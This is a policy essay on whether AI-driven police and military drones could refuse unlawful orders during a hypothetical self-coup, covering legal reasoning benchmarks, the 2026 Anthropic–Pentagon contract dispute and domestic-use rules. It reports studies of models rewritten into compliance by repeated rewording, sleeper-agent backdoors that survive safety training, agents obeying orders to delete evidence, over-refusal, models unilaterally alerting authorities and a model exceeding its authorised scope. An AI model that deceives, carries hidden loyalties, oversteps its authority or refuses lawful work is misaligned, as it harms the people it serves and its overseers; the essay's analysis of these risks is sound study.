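In the calculation with ten units, four machines running the same model had to refuse an unlawful order about 79% of the time to keep parliament as safe as human soldiers had. To be that reliable, a system has to work out what is happening, recall the relevant law, apply it to the facts, and keep to its answer when someone pushes back. It also has to carry out lawful orders, which will be nearly all the orders it receives. Current models do some of this well, but a prime minister could easily exploit their weaknesses.

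### An order that would be lawful if the facts were true

Suppose police drones are ordered to clear the parliament chamber, and the prime minister's staff falsely tell them that forty armed men have broken in and driven back the police. The staff attach a report of gunfire, a floor plan, and photographs of the "attackers", who are newly elected opposition members. The country's constitution allows force against armed insurgents whom the police cannot contain. The order would be lawful if the account were true, so even a system that knew the constitution perfectly could carry it out in good faith.

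More legal training would not help the drones recognise an unlawful order. Their cameras may detect more detail than a human captain can see, but they identify people by matching faces against a list that the ministry supplies, and the prime minister can change that list overnight. Officials can lie to the captain too, but he can look into the chamber and recognise a politician he has seen on television for years, because he relies on his own memory, which the prime minister cannot change.

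Models also perform badly when information is missing. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names and places disguised. The researchers then removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information and called the resulting loss of performance "catastrophic". A ruler who chose what to leave out could probably reduce performance further, because the gaps in this test were not designed to mislead.

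The system could catch a careless lie by asking the speaker's office for confirmation. But both a plotter and real attackers would cut that line first, so the system could learn almost nothing from parliament's silence.

### Knowing the law and applying it

Models answer legal questions well when they are given the relevant facts. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on military rules, including when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%. Most of those models are smaller or older than today's best, which would probably score higher. However, these were exam questions, which supply the relevant facts and have a correct answer.

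*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), written at the US Military Academy, describes three difficulties that make following the law harder than it looks. The invented order raises all three.

Some laws are as concrete as a line of computer code, while others, such as a duty to use only necessary force, cover countless situations. Laws also differ in whether they grant permission, like the rule that lets the prime minister declare an emergency, or forbid things, like the rule on proportionate force that limits every officer in the square all night.

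Laws also contain words whose meaning depends on how a community uses them. Schieman's example is a treaty rule that requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. The rule can be very strict or very loose, depending on what counts as reasonable. In the republic, somebody has to decide whether a man with a stone is "armed", and how badly the police must be doing before they "cannot contain" him.

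Finally, people have to read laws together. A 1907 treaty bans killing enemies "treacherously", and few newcomers would guess that lawyers read this as a ban on assassination. In the republic, the rules on the prime minister's term, emergencies and violent crowds each support her. The order to clear the chamber becomes plainly unlawful only when someone also considers parliament's right to end an emergency by a vote.

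Schieman wrote when ChatGPT was new. Language models have since become much better at this kind of reading, so his three difficulties now look surmountable, though still hard. His distinction between complying with a law and following it is still relevant. A model that learned from examples of lawful conduct will have learned something close to the rule, but nobody can say how close. It might have learned never to attack civilians, or only to avoid attacking them when other things are equal. These two rules give the same answer in most cases but different answers in situations unlike the examples. Attempts to close a parliament are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from.

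One reported episode seems to show that a military system can judge an order correctly. Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*, describes a question a user put to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot, soon after its launch. The user imagined a commander who orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot called the second command "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey."

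This evidence is weak. It rests on a Reddit screenshot and one military source who told a reporter about receiving a similar answer. The user had already supplied the decisive facts. The case is also easy, since the Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, and the chatbot may simply have repeated the manual. The chatbot was giving an opinion about a hypothetical commander and controlled no weapon, so it did not refuse anything.

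### When the courts and the executive disagree

In June 2025, President Trump took California's National Guard into federal service, and the governor sued. On 12 June a federal judge ordered the president to return the troops to the governor's command, but an appeals court suspended that order within hours. Six months later the Supreme Court, in a preliminary ruling on a similar deployment in Illinois, rejected the president's reading of the statute he had relied on.

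If the Guard had owned drones designed to obey only their lawful commander, and the drones had relied on their own interpretation of the statute, they might have obeyed the governor from the start. The Supreme Court's ruling might later have seemed to support that interpretation. But the drones would have spent six months disobeying a president whom the courts had temporarily left in command, so they should not have acted on their interpretation even if it was correct.

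While a case is pending, the sensible rule is to follow whichever court order is in force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical design that could support this by checking each act of an AI system against the statutes and court decisions in force at that moment. Such a system would have handled the events of 12 June. It would need a trustworthy record of which rulings are in force, and whoever kept that record would be as powerful as the keeper of the republic's register of officeholders.

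Even a rule that machines must follow the courts takes a side in a constitutional dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues note that some legal scholars hold "departmentalist" theories, which deny that the courts have the final word on the law. A president who agreed could say that binding machines to the courts' reading usurps his own authority to interpret the Constitution. For armed machines, the courts are still the better choice, because a check that adopted the executive's own reading of the law would do very little to constrain the executive.

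The problem is harder when no court has ruled yet. Suppose the prime minister declares that the emergency postpones parliament's first meeting. The opposition sues, but the constitutional court cannot sit until the afternoon after the vote is due. If the police drones follow the prime minister's orders until the court rules, she will have stopped the vote from taking place on time before the judges can hear the case. But if the drones stop whenever somebody files a lawsuit, any group with a lawyer can prevent the police from using them.

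The drones could instead do only what a court could later undo. They could guard the doors and keep a path open through the crowd, but they would not empty the chamber. If the vote went ahead and the court later found the election fraudulent, it could annul the result. A missed vote might be much harder to put right, because by the time the court ruled, the prime minister could have replaced half the army's commanders.

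This rule would be easy to exploit, because an action can be reversible and still affect the outcome of a dispute. Holding twelve members of parliament overnight could change a vote, even if the police release them in the morning. So the system would have to consider how an action affects the dispute as well as whether someone can reverse it. A system told to find a legal basis for an order will also usually find one, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that people need some way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation.

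### What models do when someone asks them to break the law

Models usually refuse blatant requests to violate the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes tests by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which most models refused more than 90% of such requests and the best refused more than 98%. In the 2025 survey of American troops, only between a third and a half were willing to disobey orders such as one to torture prisoners. The comparison favours the models, which had no officer supervising them, but it suggests that they can refuse to commit obvious crimes.

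A model could get the same score by refusing everything that sounds military. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The refusal rate reached 98.2%. The paper treats all these refusals as defects and argues for military models that never refuse. In *ARMOR 2025*, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, though refusals tended to cluster in questions on the most serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire. Refusal rates evidently depend a great deal on who writes the questions, so a model's refusal rate for unlawful orders means little without its refusal rate for lawful ones.

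Requests to help someone seize power are closer to the problem the republic faces. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by historical authoritarian methods. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

Hall then asked for routine code changes without stating their purpose, and only the surrounding code showed that the program served an authoritarian project. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 had refused to build a system that would use face recognition to identify protest organisers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their grades against human judgement, so the exact rates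 are provisional. But the difference between the direct and hidden requests is too large to be a grading error. The models' compliance with hidden requests matters more than any direct refusal, because a competent plotter would send the planning software a series of small technical tasks and never describe the plot.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese, on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from others, including 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The rise in refusals with the stakes is encouraging, but most models still helped most of the time.

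Those rates are hard to read as failures, because the requests named no illegal method and some of the ambitions were ordinary, such as getting a promotion at a superior's expense. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning (the step-by-step working that many models do before they answer) and sent each request only once. Li and colleagues found that explicit reasoning helped models avoid breaking the law by accident, so the models in Martorell's study might do better with reasoning on. In one result relevant to automated forces, the odds of refusing a request to take power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent rather than a person. If planning software passes orders to drones, the drones may respond differently to an order from the software than to the same order from an officer.

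*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would obey a chief executive who told them to delete evidence of a crime, with ten runs for each model. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, Grok-4 obeyed in half the runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 always refused. Sonnet 4 sometimes also tried to warn other employees or the authorities, as a system designed to refuse and report would, although the scenario had not asked it to.

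Models that choose military actions themselves can break the law without being ordered to. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. All three selected civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Li and colleagues found that the leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law of war, while small models of the kind that can run on battlefield hardware broke it in nearly 70% of cases at worst. A drone that has lost its radio link would have to rely on a model of that size.

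An AI system can also refuse requests because they threaten the government, so a refusal mechanism can protect a ruler as easily as it protects a constitution. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the place was in China than when it was in a foreign democracy or an invented country. They reacted more to organising people than to criticising the government, even when the planned activity supported the government. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know whether Chinese regulation caused this.

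*Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. A post about the research, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, considers this finding alongside Hall's: models tend to carry out authoritarian instructions and decline to help people resist them. A captain who asked an AI assistant how to avoid carrying out an unlawful order might be refused help and told to obey.

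No public test seems to cover police or military systems ordered to help their own government stay in power illegally. The military tests concern foreign enemies and the law of war, and the tests about seizing power use civilian models. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a useful template for such a test. It gives AI agents innocent requests that could lead to breaches of EU law, then compares the agents' actions with a list of legal requirements. Part of the test is private so that developers cannot train on it. A parliament could commission a similar test for its police drones, with its own constitution as the standard.

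### Asking again

A model that refuses an order may agree a minute later if someone words it differently, whereas a soldier who refuses has usually committed himself, at least in front of the people who heard him. In Hall's tests, Claude and GPT-5.4 kept resisting through longer conversations, while Grok's resistance fell sharply and DeepSeek complied with everything. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search for new wordings of requests that models had refused. Their preliminary results suggest that the models that refuse most are not the hardest to get around. In Drinkall's simulations, the average civilian harm that models accepted rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns of a crisis.

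Repeated attempts can defeat a system that usually refuses unlawful orders. If a system refuses an unlawful order 90% of the time, and each new wording gives the prime minister an independent chance, the probability that it refuses all ten of ten attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. She therefore has a 65% chance of getting it to obey at least once. If it refuses 99% of the time, ten attempts give her a 10% chance, but a hundred, which a staff officer could make in an evening, give her 63%.

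Real attempts are not independent, and a good model may refuse every version of an order for the same reason. It would still be foolish to let the commander keep trying. A refusal should lock the order, and any order that resembles it, until somebody outside her command has reviewed it, so that she gets only one attempt whatever wording she chooses.

### Outside its authorised scope

A more basic problem is that a model may not stay within its authorised scope. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably do so in internal tests. Few details are public, but the tests found the problem before release. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models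 without adequate safeguards. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents.

A model that exceeds its authority is a problem for people who want obedient machines, but not only for them. The republic's permission allows twenty police drones to use tear gas on the steps for ninety minutes. That permission does not constrain the drones if the model sends them down a side street after people to keep the steps clear. The operation would then be unlawful even though the commander's order was lawful.

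An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders may still carry them out. Its respect for the law is a limit set by training, and a model that works around one such limit to finish a task may work around another. A system designed only to decline unlawful orders might also exceed its authority, for example by locking the prime minister out of her own communications, which no law allows it to do.

Both designs therefore need limits that hold whatever the model does. A simple separate program can land a drone when it leaves its permitted area or its time runs out. Such a program works well for limits on distance, time and the number of machines, but it cannot tell whether a person is a rioter or a member of parliament.

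### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Research suggests that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that a system has no hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted concealed behaviour in models and then gave them ordinary safety training. The behaviour often survived, and one kind of training taught models to hide it better.

Investigators are much more likely to find a model's hidden aim when they have more access to the model and its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, and three found it. The team that failed could not examine the model's inner workings or its training data. An army that buys a finished model and only tests its answers is in much the same position as that team.

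Even the successful teams had help that an army would lack. They knew that something was hidden in the model, and the colleagues who hid it wanted a fair test. A supplier who planted a loyalty would try to keep the evidence out of the training records. An audit that finds nothing is some reassurance, but nobody can yet certify that a large model is free of hidden loyalties.

### One model, one mistake

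Soldiers and drones can have the same average rate of refusing unlawful orders, but if the drones all run one model, the risk that none of them refuses is much larger. Suppose 500 soldiers each have a 60% chance of refusing an unlawful order and decide independently. The number who refuse will nearly always fall between 275 and 325. If 500 drones run one model with a 60% chance of refusing, and all of them judge the order in the same way, the average is still 300, but there is a 40% chance that none refuse.

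The same applies to mistakes about lawful orders. Suppose a lawful rescue needs six of ten units, and each unit wrongly refuses 2% of the time. The chance that five or more refuse, leaving too few for the rescue, is less than one in a million if the units are human and decide independently, but one in fifty if they share an AI model and all refuse together.

The contrast is weaker in practice because soldiers influence each other and copies of a model may not always agree. In the Grok-4 runs, the same model gave different answers to the same instruction. Shared software is also easier to correct, since engineers who find a mistake can fix it in every copy, whereas no army can retrain 500 people overnight.

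Buying models from several companies could restore some of the variety found among humans and help with some errors, because models differ widely in how much they refuse. But models from different companies also share blind spots. All five of Hall's models missed the purpose of the code they were editing. Martorell and colleagues found a common political slant: both American and Chinese models were slightly more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. Companies train their models on much the same text, so a government should test whether its models make the same mistakes before relying on them to check each other.

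### How many lawful orders a refusal costs

Because unlawful orders are rare, even an accurate system can block far more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose the republic's police drones receive 100,000 orders a year, ten of them unlawful, and the system refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. In an average year it would refuse 9.5 unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, or about 105 lawful orders for each unlawful one.

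Write *u* for the share of orders that are unlawful, *d* for the share of those that the system stops, and *f* for the share of lawful orders it wrongly refuses. The number of lawful orders blocked for each unlawful one stopped is

*f* × (1 − *u*) / (*d* × *u*).

With *d* at 95%, the results are as follows.

| Share of orders that are unlawful | Lawful orders blocked per unlawful one stopped, if *f* is 1% | The same, if *f* is 0.1% |
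|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The bottom row could describe the night of the self-coup, when unlawful orders are suddenly common and the system is well worth having. The top row describes the rest of the year, when the system makes 105 mistaken refusals for each correct one. Duty officers who keep overriding mistaken refusals will soon do it without reading them, so by the night of the vote they may also override the system's refusal of the prime minister's unlawful order.

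The 1% rate is also too low an estimate for an emergency, because lawful emergency orders look suspicious. In the example of the bomb under the chamber, the prime minister lawfully orders the room cleared within ten minutes. Suppose the evacuation takes five separate orders, the system wrongly refuses 20% of orders like these, and a person needs ten minutes to override each refusal. On average the system refuses one of the five orders, and overriding that refusal takes the full ten minutes. If the refusals are independent, only about a third of evacuations (0.8⁵) proceed without a refusal. If the system instead makes the same judgement about every order in an evacuation, 80% of evacuations proceed without a refusal and the other 20% stall because it refuses all five orders.

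A faster override would save lives in that case, but the prime minister could use it too. Having the system screen fewer orders would be better. Suppose it checks only orders on a short public list, such as those to use force inside a legislature, a court or an election office, or to arrest elected members. Perhaps 50 orders a year fit the list, and five of them are unlawful. Even if the system wrongly refuses 20% of the 45 lawful orders, it blocks nine of them and stops 4.75 unlawful ones on average, or about two lawful orders blocked for each unlawful one. A duty officer might read all fourteen or so refusals a year. However, the system would no longer check the other five unlawful orders, which could include those given to the squad holding a junction until six and the squad checking forty names at a barrier.

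## Whether the limits hold when those in power want them removed

A short public list of orders that machines must not carry out unaided protects parliament only while the list stays in force. A prime minister can get around it without tricking the software, by having the interior ministry buy drones that lack it, appointing an official who will shorten it, or suspending it under her emergency powers. The second keys and divided commands of the third position are vulnerable in the same way. The United States tested one kind of limit in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted an AI supplier to drop two restrictions and the supplier refused.

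### Anthropic's two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military customers were looser than the public ones and allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

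At first the Pentagon had no complaint about Anthropic's restrictions. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon then asked for a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets a government use an AI product for any lawful purpose without further limits from the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause.

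Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he called its concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noticed that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

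Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company. The federal procurement agency announced the same day that it was suspending Anthropic's models, and within a week they were gone from the Treasury's systems.

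Anthropic received the formal designation, made under two statutes, on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

### What each side feared

Anthropic excluded lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude could carry it out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. It excluded surveillance partly because AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

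The Pentagon's argument was about who makes operational decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they proposed, any commander would object, since an officer in combat can't wait for a company's approval.

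Joel Thayer made a milder version of this argument after Lin ruled for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the think tank America First Policy Institute, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over the military's lawful uses of it.

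There is little evidence that Anthropic could suddenly shut down a model the military is using. Anthropic showed, and the government did not rebut, that the company cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also cannot see what military users ask. The limits on use were only contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

The same facts make the two exclusions a weak safeguard. If the Pentagon had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have had to rely on a leak or a news report to find out. The exclusions gave the company grounds to complain and gave any official who respected contracts a reason to hesitate.

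The two exclusions also would not have covered the order in the invented republic. Matching people at the doors against a list of forty names is not mass surveillance, and a piloted drone that drops tear gas is neither autonomous nor normally lethal. Like OpenAI's restrictions, the exclusions would have permitted the planning software, even though it would help a self-coup more than the cameras or the drones would.

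### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising official views, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and nobody had shown that Anthropic was an adversary. The statute also did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company.

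Her ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but does not protect the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon is free to choose any AI supplier. A government that loses such a case can still lawfully end the contract and buy from a company that sets fewer limits.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, dealt with the second statute. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

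This statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority held that it requires no hostile motive. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with Lin's ruling. They focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

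The majority relied partly on Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers at one agency. In Lin's account, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But the majority was worried about future operations. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Nobody who wants machines to refuse orders can dismiss this risk of wrongful refusals.

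The ruling has consequences for any machine that refuses orders. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot access the model after delivery. By the same reasoning, if a drone maker chose on its own to train its drones to refuse to clear a legislature, the government could probably treat that training as a supply-chain risk and exclude the maker. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise says the statute could now apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

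Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, raises the question of whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send its employees into a war zone without protection. The court's majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance such risks, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). That deference is normal in military purchasing, but it works badly for a safeguard against unlawful orders because it lets the people the safeguard restrains decide whether to keep it.

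Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government. The litigation was still unfinished almost nine months after the president ordered Claude's removal in a single afternoon.

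### What "any lawful use" leaves open

A lawful-use clause forbids only what the law already forbids. That still rules out a lot, since no American law permits an agency to plan a massacre or soldiers to shut down Congress. But few statutes mention AI, and some older rules protected people's privacy mainly because invading it used to take so much work.

American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. An analyst could use these records to track a few dozen people, while an AI model could track everyone who entered a square during a month of protests and list the people each of them met afterwards. The law regulates how agencies obtain records much more than what they infer from records they already have, so both uses might count as lawful.

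The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A use that breaches the directive one month may therefore comply with it the next. The government's lawyers also decide first what is lawful, so a supplier that objects is disputing a decision the government has already made.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The wording OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so this limit depends on rules that the government writes. OpenAI has said that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing. It has also said that it runs its own technical safeguards and keeps staff with security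 clearances involved, which would give it a way to notice misuse that Anthropic's arrangement lacked. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

Google's agreement for classified work reportedly allows any lawful government purpose and gives Google no veto over lawful operations. It reportedly also states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but a statement of intent is weaker than a prohibition. All three companies named much the same dangers, and the Pentagon objected to the one that claimed a right to refuse even lawful uses.

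### Lethal force and domestic use

Statutory limits are harder to bargain away than contractual ones. Three Democratic senators, Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand, have proposed bills to restrict the military's use of AI. Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch nuclear weapons. It would turn Anthropic's two exclusions into law for every supplier.

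The annual defence authorisation act was the most likely way to pass such limits. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its version for fiscal year 2027 in July. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version the same month in protest at the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by October. The surviving limits are therefore mostly in draft, above all the Senate committee's requirements for human control of autonomous weapons.

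Those requirements concern lethal force. They apply equally on a foreign battlefield and an American street, and a loyal officer at the controls would satisfy them. A rule on domestic use governs whether anyone may use the machine against the country's own people, on whose authority and for what purpose. Slotkin's ban on mass surveillance is one such rule, but it would not cover drones with tear gas. To stop the invented order, a statute would have to forbid the use of military drones at home without separate authority, or require parliament's consent for any force around its building.

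Even a good statute works only if the executive follows it. Congress passed a Russia sanctions bill in September 2026, and the president soon issued a waiver. War on the Rocks describes an administration that has denied Congress's authority to limit its power and has refused outright to follow some of Congress's directions on defence. It concludes that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements on a disobedient executive and must rely on budgets, oversight and impeachment. That is slightly too pessimistic, because people harmed by a breach can sometimes sue. But budgets, impeachment and many lawsuits take months.

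### How quickly courts acted on troop deployments

The 2025 National Guard deployments to American cities show how fast courts can act in urgent cases. In the cases over Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, state governments argued that the president had not met the conditions of the statute he used, which lets him call up the Guard against a rebellion or when he cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces". The District of Columbia made different arguments because the president always commands its Guard.

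| Deployment | From lawsuit to first ruling against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3 days | An appeals court suspended the order within hours, and the troops stayed |
| Portland | 6 days | The Pentagon sent Guard members from California instead, and the judge blocked that a day later |
| Chicago | 3 days | An appeals court let the president keep command of the troops but not deploy them |
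| Washington, D.C. | 11 weeks | An appeals court suspended the ruling, and the troops stayed into 2026 |

In September 2025, nearly three months into the Los Angeles deployment, Judge Charles Breyer also found after a trial that the troops there had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, the ban on using soldiers to enforce the law. The Supreme Court ruled on the Chicago case on 23 December, eleven weeks after Illinois had sued. It thought "regular forces" probably meant the professional military, which made the statute much narrower than the president had claimed. On 31 December he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

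The government mostly obeyed the letter of these orders. After Judge Karin Immergut blocked the use of Oregon's own National Guard in Portland, the Pentagon looked for soldiers her order did not mention. Her second order covered Guard members from every state. A ruling that names one unit lets the government substitute another, and this would be even easier with machines, which have no home state and can be brought in by lorry.

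Three days is very fast for a court, but too slow when the prime minister needs only one night. South Korea's lawmakers defeated martial law in about two and a half hours, and no American court acted nearly that fast. Immergut issued her second order about a day after her first because she already knew the facts and the law. A country could give a duty judge a similar head start by having the judge study the rules on emergencies and legislatures beforehand, as the invented republic does, so that the judge has only the facts to learn that night.

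These cases also did not involve the Insurrection Act, on which courts have deferred more to presidents. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that any court deciding whether to defer must study how Congress wrote and changed the law. Judges who do this may reach a better answer, but will probably take longer.

### Empty posts and chosen officers

A government can also leave every rule in place but weaken the people who apply them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four of the ten Pentagon AI projects it reviewed had requirements that did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI. The department had filled only three of ten authorised oversight posts.

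The review does not show that anyone left those posts empty on purpose, and the Pentagon has long struggled to recruit AI specialists. Whatever the reason, citizens get less oversight, because three people cannot do the work of ten. A minister who wanted less oversight could get it by not hiring, without signing an order that a court could overturn.

Those in power can similarly use appointments to influence the officers who might refuse an unlawful order. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth intends to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20%. There may be a sound case for having fewer, but whoever makes the cuts also decides which officers stay. *How Congress Can Regulate Military Promotions After Trump v. Slaughter* (Nevitt, 2026) calls for Congress to reform the powers to remove officers from promotion lists and to delay their promotions. That would give the captains and colonels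 whose judgement matters in a crisis less reason to fear for their careers, but it would do nothing about officers whom a secretary has already removed.

### Police rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest general rule on live facial recognition. It bans police from using the technology in public places except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. National law must also permit this, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start first and ask for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

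On the night before the vote, the prime minister could say that terrorists were in the crowd, run the cameras at parliament's doors until morning, and apply to a judge the next afternoon. The judge could order the data deleted, but the police would already have made the arrests. The prime minister could more easily hand the cameras to the army or the intelligence service, because the AI Act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. She would have to claim that watching a protest is purely a matter of national security, and a court might eventually disagree.

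Hungary tested the Act soon after the ban took effect in February 2025. In March, its parliament passed a bill the day after it was introduced. The new law let the authorities ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Lawyers and campaigners argued that this breached the Act, but the European Commission usually responds to breaches by taking the member state to court, and those cases tend to last years. Despite the law, a very large crowd marched in Budapest that June.

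Under a 2021 law, AB 481, California controls what police own rather than reviewing each use. A city's elected council must approve a public policy for "military equipment", which includes drones and ground robots, before its police may use it, and must review that approval every year. San Francisco's supervisors were acting under this law when they briefly allowed lethal police robots in 2022. Residents could protest in time because the vote was public.

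That openness does not make the limits permanent. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the supervisors. AB 481 also does not bind federal agents or Guard soldiers under the president's command. For the city's own police, though, California's approach suits a crisis better than Europe's, because a council can refuse to buy armed drones months before anyone wants to use them, while a judge who reviews an urgent use may rule too late.

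### Which safeguards are hardest to remove

The table ranks the main safeguards from easiest to hardest to remove. The order is rough because it depends on the country and on how willing a leader is to break the law openly.

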